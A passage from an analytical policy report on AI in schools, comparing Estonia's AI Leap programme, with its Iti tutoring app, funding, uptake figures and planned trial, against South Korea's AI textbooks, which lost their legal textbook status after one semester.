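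New York plans to study the effects of its pause, but officials admit they have little hard data on how much schools used AI before it, so a before-and-after comparison will be weak. The city could learn more from its pilots if it assigned places by lottery and gave the same tests to classes that missed out. Los Angeles has software that can record app use to the second, The LA Local reports, but only on the district's own devices, so it would miss the phones and home computers pupils may turn to.

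### A chatbot in place of a teacher

Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, expects that every child will have an AI tutor but only those whose parents can pay will have a human teacher. The older fear was that only rich children would have AI. Teachers are scarce and expensive, with 56,000 unfilled posts in the United States alone, while AI keeps getting cheaper. The US Department of Education has made AI, including AI tutors, a priority for federal grants. People who commented on the proposal warned that pupils would spend less time with teachers. The department agreed that the human side of learning matters but left the wording unchanged.

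Kotran, in *Tomorrow is Today*, describes a milder version of the same divide, in which well-funded schools will use AI to free teachers for deeper work, while poorer schools, without training or coaching, may use it in place of staff they lack.

Supporters of AI in schools argue that poorer pupils have the most to gain, because their schools cannot now give them enough individual help. *Optimizing AI’s Role in K-12 Education*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that personalised mathematics software works especially well for the lowest-performing pupils. It cites a study in which pupils who used a program called DreamBox for 60 minutes a week gained three times as many points as those who used it for 20. But pupils who practise longer may be keener or better supervised, which could explain some of the difference. *One Click Away* cites research on Khan Academy that found the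 opposite pattern, with weaker pupils gaining less from each hour.

So far there is little sign that AI is replacing teachers. In Campos and Singleton's survey, 88 per cent of principals said that AI never or very rarely replaces whole-class teaching. Disadvantaged schools had integrated AI less than others. Oreopoulos and Low warn against using their result to argue for replacing tutors or teachers. An adult led every session in their trial, and human tutoring still produces more learning per pupil.

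Schools are more likely to start replacing teachers with AI by using it to cover vacancies than by dismissing staff. A school that cannot find a mathematics teacher may use an AI tutor to teach the class, with an assistant in the room. Those pupils might otherwise have a string of temporary teachers, so the AI could well be an improvement. The risk is that the district then stops looking for a teacher. Federal and private funders could guard against this by requiring every school that receives money for AI tutors to report its teacher numbers and vacancies each year.

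## Two national programmes: Estonia's AI Leap and South Korea's AI textbooks

Estonia and South Korea each made a national decision about AI in schools, whereas American districts decide individually. Estonia's AI Leap gives upper secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. South Korea had private publishers build AI textbooks for children as young as eight, but parliament removed the books' status as textbooks after one semester. Estonia prepared its teachers first, which partly explains why the programmes fared differently, but South Korea also planned to spend heavily on training, and Estonian pupils use their app less than hoped.

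### Estonia starts with its teachers

AI Leap takes its name from Tiger Leap, a 1990s programme that put computers and internet access in every Estonian school. President Alar Karis launched AI Leap in February 2025, and a foundation now runs it with the education ministry. According to Apolitical's case study *AI Leap*, between 64 and 90 per cent of pupils were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, says the aim is to give them "a pedagogically guided alternative to widely used commercial AI models".

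In August 2025 the foundation began giving upper secondary teachers free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini. Schools also set up study circles, in which teachers meet once or twice a month to work out new ways of teaching. Nine regional managers support them (Markeviciute, 2026, *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*). About 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 got their own app in late January 2026. Of the country's 156 upper secondary schools, 154 have joined, according to a 2026 presentation by the foundation, whose Estonian name is TI-Hüpe.

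The World Bank also recommends starting with teachers, but the five-month gap was partly unplanned. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the EU's education policy network, gave 1 September 2025 as the start date for both pupils and teachers. At that time, schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons, and data protection rules for children were another obstacle. Parliament did not change the law until December.

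Researchers at the University of Tartu built the pupils' app, Iti, with OpenAI. It runs on ChatGPT Edu, the product California State University bought. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as whether it helps pupils plan and notice their own mistakes. The team keeps testing the app against them and adjusts it when it falls short.

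The app gives short replies and uses only Estonian, except in language lessons. This supports the national language, but it may make the app harder to use for pupils who speak Russian at home.

### Who pays in Estonia, and on what terms

Apolitical puts the budget for the pilot year at €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. Markeviciute lists contributions of €25,000, €50,000 and €100,000 or more from leading partners. Smaller companies give less. The owner of Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn, gave €3,700 and explained that the state matches every private euro, but only as long as companies keep contributing.

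Matching encourages donations, but it also makes the budget fragile. If private donations fell by €500,000, the programme would lose €1 million. Companies are most likely to cut donations in a recession, when the state would also find it hard to fill the gap.

A budget of €4 million for 20,000 pupils is €200 each. The figure may be lower, because TI-Hüpe reports private support of "over" €1 million. If the state matched only that amount, the budget would be little more than €2 million, or about €100 per pupil. Help in kind, such as staff time, might explain the difference between the two totals.

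Licences are probably a small part of the cost. California State University pays about $24 per person for its flat-fee licence. At that rate, accounts for 25,000 pupils and teachers would cost about $600,000. Most of the rest presumably goes on training, support for schools and work on the app.

AI Leap required that pupils' conversations not be used to train the model, and that the app recognise signs of distress and direct pupils to Estonian support services. OpenAI also agreed to provide technical support and help with custom versions of ChatGPT for teaching, according to its announcement, reprinted by eesti.ca. The foundation also held talks with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*. Having several possible suppliers gives it some bargaining power. It is also working on a learning app based on Gemini.

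Estonia is still exposed to its suppliers' prices. In June 2026, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics finished a risk assessment commissioned by AI Leap. One of the 12 risks it lists is a price rise that would make the app a burden on the state budget. Another is that a model built and hosted in Estonia might be worse and less secure than a foreign one, so building one to avoid price rises would carry its own risk.

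Estonia could start with a small budget because it already had computers, networks and pupils who knew how to use a chatbot. OpenAI counted one active ChatGPT account for every four Estonians. Buying each pupil a €400 laptop that lasted four years would have added €2 million a year, half as much again as the reported budget. A country whose schools lack good equipment would have to spend more to copy the programme.

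### Below target on use, and no results yet on learning

The foundation wanted 80 per cent of invitees to open a ChatGPT account and 60 per cent of account holders to use it each month. Both figures were below target in May 2026.

| May 2026 | Pupils | Teachers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 19,674 | 5,174 | |
| Opened an account | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
| Monthly users, as a share of account holders | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |
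| Monthly users, as a share of those invited | 29% | 41% | |

The teachers' figures leave out Gemini, so they understate how many teachers used AI. Pupils had only had the app for four months, and the number of accounts was still rising from 7,700 in March. But just under half of account holders used it every week in March, while slightly fewer than half used it at all in May. Either the pupils who joined later were less interested, or the early users lost interest.

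A spring survey suggests why. Pupils gave the app an average rating of 3.07, presumably out of five, against a target of 4.2. Only 20 per cent were keen to recommend it. The foundation's recommendation score, the share of keen pupils minus the share of dissatisfied ones, was −27.5, so nearly half were dissatisfied. The main complaint was that the app asks too many questions, and some pupils said ordinary ChatGPT is better. Others liked that the app does not give the answer away.

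Only 182 pupils replied, so the ratings may not be typical. The complaint is still plausible, because a tutor designed to make pupils think has to compete with free chatbots that will do their homework. If the app did more of what pupils ask, its ratings would probably rise, but pupils might learn less from it. The foundation plans to make the app more flexible in 2026/27, so it will need to check whether this happens.

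Teachers have changed their own work more than their lessons. By spring 2026 more than 90 per cent used AI at work, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the share who had changed homework because of AI rose from 66 to 71 per cent, the share who had changed how they give feedback from 43 to 48 per cent, and the share who had changed their assessment system from 29 to 31 per cent. The first survey covered 1,117 teachers and the second 880, so the last difference could easily be due to chance.

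Piret Oppi, who manages the programme, writes in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht that frequent use of AI does not mean a teacher is ready to teach with it (*Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi*, 2026). Teachers also have to understand its limits and set work that shows how a pupil reached an answer.

Support also differs between schools. Helis Luks, a student who worked as an intern at AI Leap, interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers in five schools between February and April. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), Luks describes a wide gap between the schools. In some, people could not create an account or change a password. The schools furthest ahead had managers who had taken an early interest in AI. Five schools are too few to show how common these problems are, but the foundation's own figures are also consistent with uneven support, since only 67 per cent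 of schools had active learning communities for teachers.

The effect on learning is still unknown. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of more than 9,000 pupils, in partnership with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore helping to study a tool it makes, as Google did in its trial in Sierra Leone. The researchers will combine standardised tests with pupils' chat logs and measures of motivation and persistence. The foundation plans to publish interim findings during 2026/27 and the full results in 2027/28.

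AI Leap is expanding before those results arrive. In 2026/27 it plans to reach 38,000 pupils in new tenth-grade classes and vocational schools, and to offer tools and training to as many as 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which cover grades 1 to 9. Basic-school pupils will not get the app yet. Some people think this is too cautious, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), and Visak acknowledges that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. Waiting is still reasonable, because nobody has shown that the app helps older pupils.

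### South Korea's AI textbooks

In June 2023, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's education ministry announced a plan for AI textbooks meant to give every pupil lessons suited to their level. The textbooks were mainly adaptive software of the kind schools used before chatbots, and they showed teachers how the class was doing. Some also had a chatbot or speech recognition for practising English, but generative models were not central to the product. The Korean case is therefore better evidence about how to introduce technology nationally than about how well a generative tutor teaches.

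Publishers paid to develop the textbooks and submitted them to the ministry for certification. Schools would subscribe with public money. Because South Korean schools must use official textbooks, the publishers expected a guaranteed market. One publisher told Asia Economy that it had received a commitment on textbook status (*AI Textbooks Facing Downgrade to 'Educational Materials'... Publishers Considering Legal Action*).

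The ministry cut back the plan before the first lesson. It had intended to start with mathematics, English and computer science and add other subjects by 2028. After criticism, it held back the textbooks for Korean and home economics and delayed those for social studies and science until 2027, as World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports. The ministry also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, aiming to reach all of them by 2025. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations welcomed this as a "balanced approach".

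Pupils began using the textbooks in March 2025. According to the newspaper Asia Economy, the textbooks covered English and mathematics in the third and fourth grades of elementary school, and English, mathematics and computer science in the first year of middle school and of high school.

Many parents had opposed the plan from the start because they thought their children already spent too much time on screens. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025) describes technical failures, legal confusion and growing public opposition during the semester. Because of the legal confusion, teachers had to plan a year's lessons without knowing whether they would still have the textbook in the autumn.

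### How the textbooks lost their status

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him. Later that month the opposition passed a bill to reclassify the textbooks as "educational material", which each school may choose or ignore. The ministry said it would ask parliament to reconsider, and would let schools decide in 2025 even if the books kept their textbook status, according to another report in Asia Economy. The ministry had planned for all schools to adopt them. About 30 per cent did, according to a Korea Herald report reprinted in AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks leaving schools companies without funding*.

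On 4 August 2025, under a new government, parliament passed a similar bill. It limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", as translated in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks, leaving schools, companies without funding* (The Star, 2025). The AI textbooks lost their legal status, and schools lost the public money for subscriptions. Some schools had already secured a budget for the second semester, but one computer science teacher said it was "almost impossible to use them in class" without the funding. By June 2026 the textbooks served only as supplementary reference material, according to *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* (Hong, 2026).

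The industry puts its investment at 800 billion won, or $520 million. Suppose each of the four grades has 440,000 pupils and the adopting schools have an average share of them:

4 grades × 440,000 pupils × 30% = 528,000 pupils

$520 million ÷ 528,000 pupils = $985 per pupil

This rough figure leaves out what the state spent on training, devices and subscriptions, and includes work on textbooks for subjects and grades that had not started yet. The publishers' costs were reasonable for a compulsory national product but far too high for an optional one. If four million pupils had used the textbooks for four years, the same investment would have come to about $33 per pupil a year.

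Several companies sued the ministry in April 2025. Publishers, teachers, parents and pupils challenged the new law in the Constitutional Court that November, and in June 2026 about ten publishers filed a claim for damages in Seoul. Hong reports that they want hundreds of billions of won. Two of the companies thought to have lost most, Chunjae Education and Mirae N, are preparing separate suits. If the publishers win, taxpayers will pay part of the cost of developing textbooks that few pupils use.

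### Pace, preparation, losses and reach

South Korea took 21 months to go from announcement to classroom, while Estonia took 11. Even so, Yoo (2025), in *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters to more than edtech firms*, reports that supporters of South Korea's new law saw it as a necessary pause after a hasty launch. Estonia could move faster because it adapted a finished product, whereas Korean publishers had to write and certify new products. Estonia also began with pupils of about 16 and over, for whom a faulty or distracting tool is less worrying than for eight-year-olds.

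Estonian teachers had five months with the tools before their pupils got the app, while the Korean ministry was still aiming to finish training teachers in the year the textbooks arrived. Estonian teachers also learned with colleagues in their own schools, where they could discuss a lesson that had just gone wrong. The amount of money does not explain these differences. If South Korea has about 500,000 teachers, $760 million over three years is roughly $500 per teacher a year. AI Leap's whole budget comes to about €800 per teacher for the pilot year, and that has to cover the pupils too.

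South Korea stood to lose far more than Estonia by abandoning its programme. The publishers' $520 million was about 41 per cent of a combined $1.28 billion, assuming the ministry spent its whole training budget. Some of that spending keeps its value, because publishers can reuse some exercises and still offer the textbooks as optional material, and teachers keep what they learned about digital technology. Estonia mostly pays for accounts and people's time year by year. If it left OpenAI, it would lose the work of fitting the app to ChatGPT, but it could use the 19 criteria to test another model. Its sponsors gave money without expecting sales, so they would have little reason to sue.

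Neither country has shown that it reached pupils in weaker schools. Estonia came closer, since it offered the app in nearly every upper secondary school. This largely closes the gap in access for those pupils, but Luks's interviews suggest a wide gap in use. Vocational pupils, who often had lower marks at basic school, also had to wait a year. In South Korea, a compulsory textbook would have reached every school, which was one of the plan's merits. Once the textbooks became optional, access depended on each school's choice and, after August 2025, also on whether the school could pay for them. Schools with small budgets were probably among the first to drop them.

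### Did teacher preparation make the difference?

Preparing teachers probably helped Estonia avoid some of South Korea's trouble. Teachers who have used a tool for months can handle a failed log-in or a wrong answer in front of a class, and they are less likely to feel that the ministry has forced it on them. Estonia's programme has survived and grown, but that does not show that it has worked. Only 29 per cent of invited pupils used the app in May 2026, a low share despite the preparation. This figure is not directly comparable with South Korea's 30 per cent, which counts schools rather than pupils.

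Estonia's small size made its kind of support easier to provide. Each regional manager looks after about 17 schools. South Korea has roughly 12,000 schools, so it would need about 700 managers to do the same. A careful introduction is more expensive in a large country, but it is still possible because the country can start with one region or one grade. South Korea chose four grades across the whole country.

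Politics explains the timing of the Korean reversal better than teacher training does. The textbooks were a flagship policy of a president whom parliament impeached and the Constitutional Court removed from office in April 2025, and the opposition had little reason to keep them. A change of government is less of a threat to Estonia's programme, because the head of state, who stands above party politics, launched it and companies share the cost. But politics cannot fully explain the Korean reversal. The ministry had already dropped or delayed several subjects after criticism, and months before the final vote, most schools did not adopt the textbooks when it let them choose.

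The type of product seems to matter at least as much as the training. An Estonian pupil who dislikes Iti can ignore it and open ordinary ChatGPT, so discontent shows up as low use and poor ratings. Korean parents who disliked a compulsory textbook had to persuade the ministry or parliament to change it. Funding for the Korean textbooks also depended on one legal definition, so a single vote could remove it from every school. If South Korea had offered the textbooks as optional material from the start, publishers would have invested less and the ministry could have expanded whatever teachers chose to keep.

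The two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each cause mattered. Estonia could test the role of teacher preparation with data it already collects. If study circles help, pupils in schools with active circles should use the app more, and learn more from it, than pupils in similar schools without them. But keen schools are more likely to run a circle, so the foundation would get a clearer answer by choosing at random which of the new vocational schools first receive extra help with their circles.
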